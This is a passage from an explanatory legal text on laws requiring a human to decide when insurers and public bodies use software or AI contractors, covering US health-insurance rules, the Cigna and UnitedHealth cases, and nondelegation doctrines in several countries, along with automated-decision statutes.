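Health insurers pay only for treatment that is "medically necessary", and deciding whether a treatment meets that standard takes clinical judgment. Several American laws therefore allow only a qualified person to refuse coverage on that ground. This is a "human must decide" rule, as defined earlier, and it applies whether the insurer uses its own software or a supplier's.

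The best-known law on this question is California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer may still use software in the review, directly or through a contractor, if the tool does not rely solely on data about groups of patients and is open to inspection by the state. The law does not stop software from approving care.

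A similar rule has applied since January 2024 to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal health cover to older and disabled Americans. A plan must base its decision on the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance applying this rule to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it may not end the care based on the prediction alone.

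States that followed California chose noticeably different words.

| Law | In force | Limit on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Mid-2026 | A medical director must review each denial personally and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

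"Sole basis" is the weakest wording, because almost any human involvement adds a second basis. "Wholly or partly" is far stricter and, read literally, could cover a model whose risk score leads a doctor to refuse, although Texas allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's law focuses on the doctor and does not restrict the software.

State laws of this kind also leave a large gap, because a federal statute on employee benefits generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to plans that employers fund themselves, the plans behind ACHI's figures. Federal regulations require those plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a refusal based on medical judgment, but not when they first refuse. A Californian's protection against an automated refusal can therefore depend on how the employer finances the plan, which few employees have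 reason to know.

### 300,000 refusals and 100 hours

Insurers have defended automated refusals by pointing to the doctor who signed them. In March 2023 ProPublica described PXDX, a Cigna system that checked whether Cigna accepted the billed procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna did not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for refusal. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused some 60,000 claims in a month.

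Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it served to speed up payment, and that doctors used it only after patients had received their treatment, so nobody went without care. The last point is fair as far as it goes, although those patients could still receive the bill. The first hardly matters, because the complaint was that the doctors did not read the files, and a more capable model would not have changed that. California already required a qualified professional to make such refusals when Cigna's doctors were signing them. Policyholders sued in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to go ahead. SB 1120 is more explicit about what the professional must consider, which gives a regulator something to check against the time spent. (How people review a model's output in practice, and how often they overrule it, is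 a subject with its own experiments.)

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long Medicare Advantage patients would need care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company cut off care when the estimated period ended, overrode the patients' own doctors and disciplined employees who departed from the forecast. Payerchin reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said that its medical directors, not the tool, make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria.

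According to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of prior-authorisation denials (refusals to approve treatment in advance) were reversed on appeal. Social media posts presented this as a "90% error rate" for the AI, as Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%. It could still be very high, and the insurer would have little reason to find out, since a wrong refusal that nobody appeals costs it nothing.

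In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim rests on plan documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs argue that a program made them instead. In March 2026, Zachary reports, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict. In late September 2026 Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, described a case that had survived a major challenge and produced internal information from the company. The nH Predict documents should show how often staff departed from the forecast, which will matter more than the reversal rate. An insurer anywhere can make this kind of promise in its policy documents, and may then owe its customers a human decision even if no statute requires one.

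### A vendor paid from the savings

Medicare is now trying an arrangement that Delaware would forbid a private administrator to use. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires no prior authorisation for most treatments. Under the WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. The trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS planned for it to run for six years.

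CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent. The published terms set this share at 10% to 20%, adjusted for quality. A company could earn $1,000 to $2,000 if it refuses a $10,000 procedure and the patient never has it, but it earns nothing from a request it approves. A provider can resubmit a refused request any number of times, or skip the screening and have the claim reviewed before payment.

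A licensed clinician, not the software, must make any finding that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules. This satisfies a rule that a qualified person must decide, but the clinician works for the company that shares in the savings, and the rule doesn't address that conflict of interest. CMS has a real problem to solve, since Medicare has spent billions on skin substitutes of doubtful value, and it can audit the companies and lower their pay for poor quality. Still, the quality adjustment has to outweigh an incentive to deny that applies to every request. Paying per review, as Delaware allows, would have avoided this conflict, though it would also have given the companies less reason to find waste.

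### What insurance supervisors ask of AI

European supervisors have not required a person to make any claims decision. In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI. According to the consultancy iason, the opinion covers systems outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act and asks insurers to assess each system's impact and adopt proportionate controls. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life and health insurance, but it does not name the handling of private health claims. So a model that helps set a patient's premium falls under the Act's stricter rules, while one that recommends refusing to cover that patient's operation will usually fall under EIOPA's opinion.

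Under the opinion, the insurer remains responsible for systems it buys as well as those it builds. If a supplier withholds information as a trade secret, EIOPA expects the insurer to get assurance in other ways, such as contract terms, audits and tests. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence*, published in July 2025 by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards, also holds that the board and senior managers remain accountable, including for models from third parties. The paper explains how existing principles apply to AI and adds no new requirements. US insurance regulators are considering rules that would apply directly to the companies that sell such models.

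Under proportionate control, an insurer does not have to pay a doctor to review a duplicate invoice. The drawback is that the insurer makes the first assessment of how much harm a mistake would cause, while someone else usually bears that harm.

### The health insurer's claims

The insurer in the running example hired a claims administrator whose software connects directly to an AI provider. Suppose a patient asks for 20 sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation, and the software recommends paying for 12.

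In the EU, the administrator could lawfully make that decision, and Solvency II would let it use software to do so, though national law or data protection law may add limits. The insurer would have treated claims handling as critical, obtained its management body's approval and notified the supervisor. It would also need to know about the AI provider, because EIOPA expects it to approve any further outsourcing of a critical function. An administrator that moved its claims reading to a foundation model without telling the insurer could put the insurer in breach. Someone at the insurer must also be competent to judge whether the recommendation of 12 sessions was sound.

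In California, a qualified professional would have to decide whether to adopt the same recommendation, because cutting 20 sessions to 12 modifies care. The software could approve all 20 by itself. A sensible design would therefore let the software approve clear cases and send the rest to a clinician. But the clinician may have too many cases to review properly. A clinician who receives 300 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is less time than it would take to read a patient's history.

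Under a rule like Delaware's, the insurer would also have to ask where the figure of 12 came from. If its own written criteria set 12 sessions as the usual course, it did its job, and the clinician can decide whether this patient needs more. If the administrator typed the figure into the model's standing instructions, the administrator has written a claims criterion, which is the insurer's responsibility. If nobody chose the number and it came from the model's training, the insurer can hardly claim to have determined the procedure, even if a doctor signed every refusal. The insurer could check by running a few hundred old claims through the software and comparing the answers with its own criteria, and could repeat the test after every update.

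## Which public decisions may not be handed to a private contractor?

Public law limits who may use a power at all, whereas insurance law mostly limits how much of an insurer's money an outsider may commit. The limit in public law exists because a city office has only the powers that the law gives it. Under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. The legislature has delegated the decision on benefits to the city, so the city cannot pass it on to its IT contractor unless the law allows this.

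*Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, by Willis, treats the maxim that a delegate may not delegate as at most a rule of construction, meaning a presumption about what a statute intends. A court that applies it asks whether the legislature meant the body to make the decision itself, and the answer can differ between two powers in the same statute.

### The port manager and the dockers

The standard English example comes from the London docks. In April 1950 fourteen lightermen, who moved cargo on barges, refused to load raw sugar outside their customary hours. Under a 1947 scheme, only a local board with equal numbers of workers' and employers' representatives could suspend a docker. The board had left suspensions to the port manager, who had handled them under wartime rules. He suspended the men for seven days without pay before he received their explanations.

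In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the England and Wales Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect because the person who imposed them had no power to do so. The men won even though they may well have deserved their punishment, since by then they had accepted that the employer's orders were lawful.

The board had practical reasons for letting the port manager suspend dockers. He dealt with some 2,000 cases a year, and nobody doubted his good faith. Lord Justice Singleton said a heavy workload did not justify the delegation. Lord Justice Denning thought the board could cope if one member from each side took a week's cases at a time. He said a body can often delegate administrative functions but rarely judicial ones. Suspending a docker was judicial because the board had to investigate a charge, hear the man's explanation and decide whether he was guilty.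 The board also could not approve the manager's decisions afterwards, since it had no power to authorise them beforehand.

The House of Lords applied the same rule in *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), where a disciplinary committee had dismissed a docker in the board's place. It held that he was entitled to damages.

The rule would apply to an AI provider whose model took the port manager's place. A benefits office that must decide whether a resident lied about income has a task much like the board's. If the vendor's software stopped the payment on its own, the office could not make that decision valid by approving a list of stopped payments at the end of the month. Using a model to rank the files or draft the letter does not break the rule, as long as the office then reaches its own decision.

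English courts addressed this question in the 1920s in disputes about cinemas. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had allowed cinemas to show only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body, and the court held that the council had given away its own power. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, a court accepted a similar condition because the council had kept the right to make exceptions. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice to government lawyers, applies the same reasoning to automated systems. A public body may take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. A city that bought a model's risk ranking and treated every "high risk" label as binding would be giving away its power, as the council did in *Ellis*.

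### Why officials may decide and contractors may not

Ministers could not work under a strict version of the maxim, because statutes give them far more decisions than they could take in person. The Court of Appeal solved this problem in 1943, in a case where a company called Carltona challenged the wartime requisitioning of its factory because an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The court held that an official may normally exercise the minister's powers in the minister's name. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), a barristers' presentation, quotes later judgments that treat the official as the minister's alter ego and the decision as the minister's own.

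On this view the minister has not delegated anything. In *Medieval institutions*, an essay published by the Bar Council, Illingworth points out that the usual rules on delegation, including the duty to keep close control of the delegate, therefore do not apply. Illingworth expects problems when an algorithm makes or helps to make a decision in the minister's name.

The principle makes sense for officials because the minister is responsible to Parliament for what they do and can give them orders. A software company has only a contract with the department, so its staff are not the minister's alter ego. According to Sales, nobody can assume that the principle extends to an automated system either, even one inside the department, or that a statute allowing delegation to a person allows delegation to a machine. (Whether a machine's output counts as a decision at all is a separate legal question.)

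Some powers are so serious that a minister may not delegate them even to officials. In July 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. He tried to escape twice and was convicted both times. Decades later, official papers suggested that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally, and that a junior minister had considered this one. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the detention was unlawful, so he had not escaped from lawful custody. In deciding that the Secretary of State had to act personally, the court considered the structure and wording of the legislation and the importance of the subject. It also found no evidence that this would have placed an impossible burden on the minister.

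Commentators disagreed about how far the Gerry Adams judgment reaches. Lock (2020), in *The Gerry Adams judgment*, warned that people might now challenge a significant number of decisions taken by officials. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona*, thought the ruling consistent with earlier cases and unlikely to have far-reaching consequences. Daly's reading fits the court's main argument, which rested on unusual wording that separated making a custody order from signing it. But the court's side remark that there is no general legal presumption that officials may take a minister's decisions supports Lock's warning. Without that presumption, a department that wants to automate a serious decision must first show that even its own staff may take it.

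### What the 1994 Act allows

Under the *Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994*, a minister or council may authorise a company to exercise one of their functions for up to ten years, once a minister has made an order naming that function. They can withdraw the authorisation at any time and may go on exercising the function themselves.

The Act covers only functions that an official could exercise, so a decision that a minister must take in person cannot go to a contractor. It also excludes four kinds of function:

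- the jurisdiction of courts, and of tribunals that exercise the judicial power of the state
- functions that necessarily interfere with or affect a person's liberty, whether someone exercises them or fails to
- powers to enter, search or seize property
- powers to make subordinate legislation, the detailed rules that ministers and councils issue under an Act

These exclusions have exceptions. For example, a council may hire a company to seize goods for unpaid council tax. Parliament can also make an exception by passing a separate statute, as it did in 1991 when it let private companies run prisons.

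None of the four exclusions covers an ordinary benefits decision. A 1996 order lets English councils contract out decisions on housing allocation and homelessness, and regulations from 2002 do the same for housing benefit. A contractor may therefore decide which residents in England receive housing support, which would be unlawful without the order.

The law treats the contractor's actions as the council's own, except in criminal proceedings and in disputes over the contract between them. A resident who loses a home because of the contractor's mistake can therefore challenge the council. The council can always withdraw the authorisation, but if it does so early, the contractor may treat this as a breach of contract and claim compensation.

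The Act permits "such person" as the council authorises, or that person's employees, to exercise the function. If a council authorises a benefits company that uses a foundation model to decide cases, the AI provider has no authority from the council, and these provisions do not let the company authorise anyone else. The company is a delegate, so the old maxim that a delegate may not delegate applies to it. Its staff may consult the model, but if the model in practice decides cases, a resident could argue that somebody without authority has exercised the council's power.

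The exclusion for liberty would stop a council or minister from contracting out a decision to detain someone, but probably not from buying a score that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Even if the score influences officials, it does not *necessarily* affect anyone's liberty while they remain free to ignore it.

### Three American rules

American lawyers use "nondelegation" for several limits, and a contract that satisfies one may violate another. The Constitution restricts what Congress and federal agencies may delegate to private parties. A separate rule requires an agency to have permission from Congress before it transfers its powers to outsiders. A third set of rules reserves some work for federal employees.

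The constitutional rule comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the private parties setting the rules often had interests that conflicted with those of the businesses that had to obey them. Congress then changed the law so that boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or modify. The court upheld that version in 1940.

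The U.S. Supreme Court most recently considered this question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, a private non-profit estimates the expenses and adds up the telephone companies' expected revenue, and the FCC divides the expenses by the revenue to set the rate. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a company with expected revenue of $10 million owed $2.52 million. Critics said that the FCC had given a private company the power to set what is in effect a tax.

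Six of the nine justices rejected this argument. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy and requires it to ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. The challengers also complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The majority answered that a private recommendation is lawful if it cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It added that a low rate of rejections proves little, because the agency may have paid no attention, settled its objections informally beforehand, or written rules that left little to disagree about.

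The test is therefore who has the final say, and it would rarely rule out using an AI provider. A federal agency could accept every one of a model's recommendations for a year and still meet the test, as long as none took effect without its approval. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that a separate rule against private delegation exists. The rule might still bar software that cuts off a benefit without any official act, although the government would probably reply that it had approved the criteria in advance. An AI provider would also differ from the private administrator in the FCC case in two ways. No agency appoints its board, and a vendor that earns a share of the savings from refusals, as the companies in Medicare's WISeR trial do, has a stake in the outcome, much as the coal producers did.

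The statutory rule is stricter. In *US Telecom v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC could not let state regulators decide where local telephone companies had to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Courts normally presume that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff, but it needs positive evidence of permission from Congress to delegate them to an outsider, whether a state or a company. The court reasoned that responsibility is less clear when an outsider decides than when the agency's own staff do, and that an outsider may pursue aims the agency does not share.

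The court accepted that outsiders may gather facts and give advice, and that an agency may make its approval depend on a reasonable condition, such as a permit from a state. But it warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp someone else's decision and call it advice. Vaguely claiming to have kept final authority would not make the arrangement lawful. This warning is in tension with the Supreme Court's remark about freely given approval. The two are compatible in principle, since one case concerned a statute and the other the Constitution, but agencies will surely quote the 2025 ruling when someone accuses them of approving a model's output without reading it.

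An AI provider that extracts income from payslips is gathering facts, and one whose model suggests an award is giving advice. If the model's output becomes the award, the agency needs permission from Congress. Congress sometimes gives that permission. For example, private companies make the first decision on most traditional Medicare claims under a statute that lets the government hire them to do so.

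### Work reserved for federal employees

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Such functions include work that requires discretion in applying the government's authority or value judgements in making its decisions, including those on money and entitlements. Gathering information and giving advice do not normally count.

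In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets the government's purchasing rules, explained the definition in Policy Letter 11-01. The letter lists functions that only federal employees may perform, and functions "closely associated" with them, which contractors may perform if the agency supervises them more closely.

| Activity | Federal employees only | A contractor may help, with extra oversight |
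|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Deciding what a regulation says and how it applies | Supporting its development |
| Budget | Deciding what to request | Preparing the budget |
| Public requests for documents | Approving a response that needs judgement | Preparing the response |
| Purchasing | Awarding the contract | Advising the officials who compare the bids |

The policy letter uses two tests. The first covers functions that belong to the government by their nature because they involve sovereign power, such as commanding troops. The second covers discretion. A contractor has too much discretion if its choice commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing rules limit the choice to an acceptable range and officials have final approval or regular oversight. The letter also goes further than *Consumers' Research* in addressing approvals that mean little. A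 contractor can break the rule if its work is so extensive, or so close to a finished government product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision.

That wording could cover a vendor whose software delivers a complete case file, a recommended refusal and a letter ready to send. It would not cover a model that sorts applications by date or finds missing signatures. Software that ranks files falls between the two. If officials eventually read every file, the order matters little, but if they have time for only the top 200 of 5,000, the ranking determines which ones they read.

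The lists were not written with software in mind. For example, one entry reserves drafting testimony to Congress for federal employees, so an agency may not hire a consultant to write it. An official who asks an AI model for a draft and then corrects it has probably used a tool, not a contractor, although most of the words may come from an outside company in both cases. The rule depends on who does the work, so it gives little guidance when another company's software does it.

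The rule is also weakly enforced and narrow in reach. The FAIR Act lets contractors and federal employees' representatives challenge an agency's list of work suitable for outsourcing, but it gives no such right to people who are refused a benefit. Neither the Act nor the policy letter binds cities, whose limits come mostly from state law. The Texas Supreme Court, for example, held in 1997 that judges should weigh eight factors, including whether a public body can meaningfully review the private party's actions and whether that party has a financial interest in them. The city in the running example would do fairly well on both counts, because its appeals office rereads the file and its contractor is paid a flat fee.

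### Civil servants, force and discretion in Europe

Article 33(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, says that the state must as a rule entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to public servants who owe it a special duty of service and loyalty. These are mostly career civil servants, who may not strike. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court heard a complaint from a patient whom staff had locked in his room at a secure psychiatric hospital in Hesse, run by a company under private law. The court agreed that locking up a patient is an exercise of sovereign authority and that saving money could not by itself justify an exception. It still upheld the arrangement, partly because a public body owned the whole company.

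Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to smaller matters. In January 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt threw out a parking fine of 15 euros because the warden worked for a private agency that had lent staff to the city. A few weeks earlier it had rejected speed measurements that a private firm's employee had taken for a municipality. The court treated detecting an offence, as well as imposing the fine, as the state's job.

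The German test is therefore whether a task involves coercive authority, and it can cover quite early steps in a case. If a vendor took images from speed cameras, decided on its own servers who had broken the limit and sent the city a list of offenders, the arrangement would be legally doubtful even if a civil servant signed each fine. A tool that a civil servant operates to read number plates carries much less legal risk. Benefits are harder to classify. Lawyers disagree about whether granting them exercises sovereign authority in this sense, and many German welfare officers are ordinary public employees rather than career civil servants.

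France's constitutional rule is narrower but stronger. In decision 2021-940 QPC, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, held that the state may not delegate to private parties general police powers inherent in the use of public force. This was the first principle the court recognised as part of France's constitutional identity, so EU law does not automatically override it. Air France had challenged its duty to fly back travellers whom the border police turn away. The court upheld the duty because the airline only had to provide transport, while the police remained responsible for guarding the travellers and using force against them.

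The ban can apply even where nobody uses force. In 2011 the same court struck down a provision that would have let private companies run street cameras for public authorities and watch the footage, because this amounted to general surveillance of public places. A vendor's software may still be able to help the police watch the street. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the state buy software that detected events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags. The software could only draw attention to an event, and no decision about an individual could rest on its signal alone. A French city that used a model to rank benefit claims would not breach the police rule, though it would have to comply with other laws.

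A 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Meroni v High Authority*, limits what EU institutions may delegate. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had entrusted two Brussels bodies under private law with a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use can be checked against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own. The delegate must also meet the duties that bind the institution, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

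The High Authority said that it adopted the Brussels bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The court took this as proof that the High Authority had in fact delegated the power. An American court applying *Consumers' Research* might have been satisfied that the High Authority approved the figures, but the European court considered whether it could have done anything else.

In 2014 the court softened the rule by letting the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in emergencies. The regulator is a public body created by EU legislation, and the regulation closely defined when it could act. *Meroni* remains a serious obstacle for an AI provider that works for an EU institution. A model that checks whether a grant application is complete applies criteria that anyone can verify. A model that ranks applications by "promise" makes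 choices that the institution may be unable to explain or correct, so adopting its ranking unchanged would look much like adopting the scrap figures in *Meroni*. The doctrine does not govern a ministry or city acting under national law.

### Is choosing the software already policymaking?

All these rules concern what happens after a public body starts using a system. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that much of the delegation has already happened by then. A machine-learning system contains choices about what to predict, which data to use and which mistakes to tolerate. If an agency buys the system the way it buys office furniture, it adopts those choices without discussing them, and possibly without knowing it.

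Suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. At one setting, a vendor's system flags 150 fraudulent claims and 600 honest ones. At another, it flags 100 of each. The first setting catches 50 more fraudulent claims but also leads the city to investigate 500 more honest people. If the city council wrote that trade-off into its guidance, residents could argue about it at a public meeting, but if the vendor sets it as a default, it may not appear in any document the council reads.

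Purchasing rules do not fill this gap, since they mainly aim to secure a good price and fair competition among bidders. The US Administrative Procedure Act usually requires federal agencies to invite public comment on new rules, but it exempts matters relating to contracts. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the adoption of AI systems as policymaking, which would mean giving reasons, taking expert advice and involving the public. They also want systems that officials can question and adjust during use.

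The usual reply is that agencies have always bought tools. Tax offices run commercial software, and pension offices use life tables that outside statisticians drew up. Nobody calls this an unlawful delegation, and agencies would get very little done if they had to hold a hearing for every spreadsheet. Coglianese and Lehr developed this argument further in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They compared algorithms to the measuring instruments agencies already rely on, and pointed out that people still choose an algorithm's goal. An algorithm also has no business interests, unlike the producers in *Carter Coal*.

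This reply works well for tools with a right answer that outsiders can check. An agency can test whether a thermometer is accurate without knowing how the manufacturer built it. The reply works less well for judgments such as "likely to be fraudulent" or "vulnerable enough for priority housing", because people disagree partly about what those words should mean. It also depends on somebody in the agency having chosen the goal. Although an algorithm may have no commercial interest, the company that set its defaults does, and may prefer settings that produce impressive savings in a sales presentation.

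The problem is easier in one respect when a product is built on a foundation model, because the vendor's standing instructions to the model are usually in ordinary language. A city could demand to see them, have its elected council approve the parts that amount to policy, and require notice before the vendor changes them. If the vendor instructs the model to treat missed appointments as a sign of dishonesty, a councillor can object without knowing anything about machine learning. The instructions do not show what the model learned in training, so the city would also need to test the product on past cases before signing the contract, as the health insurer could.

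## Can software lawfully make an official decision?

A city that writes and runs its own benefits software avoids every limit on private contractors, but it still has a legal problem. The statute normally gives the power to decide claims to the council or a named official, who must be satisfied that the claimant qualifies. If a program calculates the result and sends the letter without any official considering the claim, perhaps nobody has legally made a decision.

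Whether software's output legally counts as a decision matters to residents because they can usually appeal only against a decision. It also matters when the outcome favours them, because an office may be able to withdraw a payment it never legally granted. An Australian taxpayer lost relief worth about $300,000 in a similar way.

### The letter nobody read

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a bill for $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an official, spoke to both men, and on 8 December the office sent a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. This "payout figure" included an estimate of the interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time.

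According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced the letter and sent it from another place. He had not read it and could not explain how the sentence about interest got in. He also said he had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority to waive so much. The office later told Pintarich that the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive in December 2014 and could not use it again.

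Pintarich lost by two votes to one. All three judges agreed with him that the letter offered to settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority took this test from a refugee case about when a tribunal member's decision became final. The member in that case had certainly made up his mind. The majority admitted that the result for Pintarich might seem unfair, but they expected such cases to be rare.

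Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that the test described how people usually decide things, but thought it might soon be "an artefact of the past". Several Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and people became involved only when someone asked for a review. Kerr would have asked whether the act was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. On that approach, Celantano had made a decision, just as if he had dictated a letter and signed the typist's faulty version without checking it. Kerr also worried that the bank may have lent money it would otherwise have refused to lend.

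The majority's test produces more awkward results as software does more of the work. If a program grants 10,000 payments without any official forming a view, the office could in principle disown them all, and if it refuses 10,000, the claimants could argue that their claims are still undecided. However, the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue, and the case concerned a person using a template, not a fully automated system. Its prediction that mismatches between letters and officials' decisions would be rare looks weaker now, because a template repeats the same sentences, which somebody can check once, whereas a foundation model composes each letter afresh.

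### Statutes that supply the missing official

Parliament can remove the doubt by passing a law. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, inserted in 2001, lets the minister use computer programs for any decision the minister may or must make, as LSJ's *Computer says no* explains. The Act then treats the program's decision as the minister's own, which lawyers call deeming. Deeming makes the mental process irrelevant because the law attributes the output to a person. Another section lets the minister substitute a decision that is better for the applicant if the program was not working properly.

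Clauses authorising automated decisions are now common in Australian legislation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances. Only some include safeguards. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists one that covers benefits, section 6A of the social security administration Act.

Deeming provisions attribute a program's decision to a person, who need not know anything about the case. The Migration Act has one condition that could restrict the use of an outside model. When a senator asked in 2012 what authority the immigration department had for software that invited skilled migrants to apply for visas, the department's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) cited section 495A, which describes programs used "under the Minister's control". That phrase easily covers a program on the department's own servers. It is much harder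 to apply to a model that an AI provider runs on its own machines and replaces when it chooses, even if the department can stop using the model at any time.

The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises departments that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision, and that the legislation should name a person, by title, who has ultimate responsibility. Some decisions require judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person, while others rest on objective criteria. The note advises departments to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a clause to automate decisions that require judgement. One concern is that a program may apply fixed criteria to cases that officials ought to consider on their merits.

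### Germany's limit on discretion

Germany has had a rule on automated official decisions since 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act covers the "administrative act", a binding ruling on an individual case such as the refusal of a permit. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue one fully automatically if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

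Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an office "may" make a payment. A margin of judgement is narrower and exists where the courts let the authority assess whether a condition is met, as with marks in a state examination. Many vague terms in German law give the authority no such margin, because a court will decide for itself what they mean and whether they apply. Section 35a therefore does not exclude every decision that needs careful thought.

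Section 35a allows automation only where another provision permits it. The separate codes for tax and social benefits both allow full automation unless something in the case calls for an official. A taxpayer can bring an official in by writing an explanation in a free-text field on the return. The social code also requires the office to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would not pick up. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) describes how automation lets civil servants concentrate on unusual cases, so that they come to resemble a "process manager".

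An Australian deeming clause can cover any decision Parliament chooses, whereas the German rule depends on the kind of decision. The German rule suits a program that calculates a pension from a salary record. It leaves less room for foundation models, which are attractive mainly because they can handle untidy cases, such as a four-page letter explaining a missed deadline.

### What French and Italian judges require

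In 2018 French senators challenged a law that let public authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. They argued that the authorities would be giving up their power to machines. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, reasoning that the authority fixes the rules and criteria in advance and the algorithm only applies them. It relied on these conditions:

- The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so because of certain official secrets, such as those protecting national security, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
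- The person can ask the authority to reconsider, and this time the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. In a lawsuit, the judge can order it to disclose how the algorithm works.
- The algorithm may not decide alone if it processes sensitive data, for example about health, religion or ethnic origin.
- The authority must master the algorithm and its changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to their case.

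The Conseil also inferred from the last condition that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted in April 2019 (judgment 2270) that a ministry may use software to assign teachers to posts, but it ruled for the teachers who had challenged the results. The education ministry had used the software under a 2015 national hiring plan. It sent some teachers far from where they had asked to work while lower-ranked colleagues did better, and the ministry could not show why. The court held that an algorithm must be knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it applies, and that a judge must be able to review all of this.

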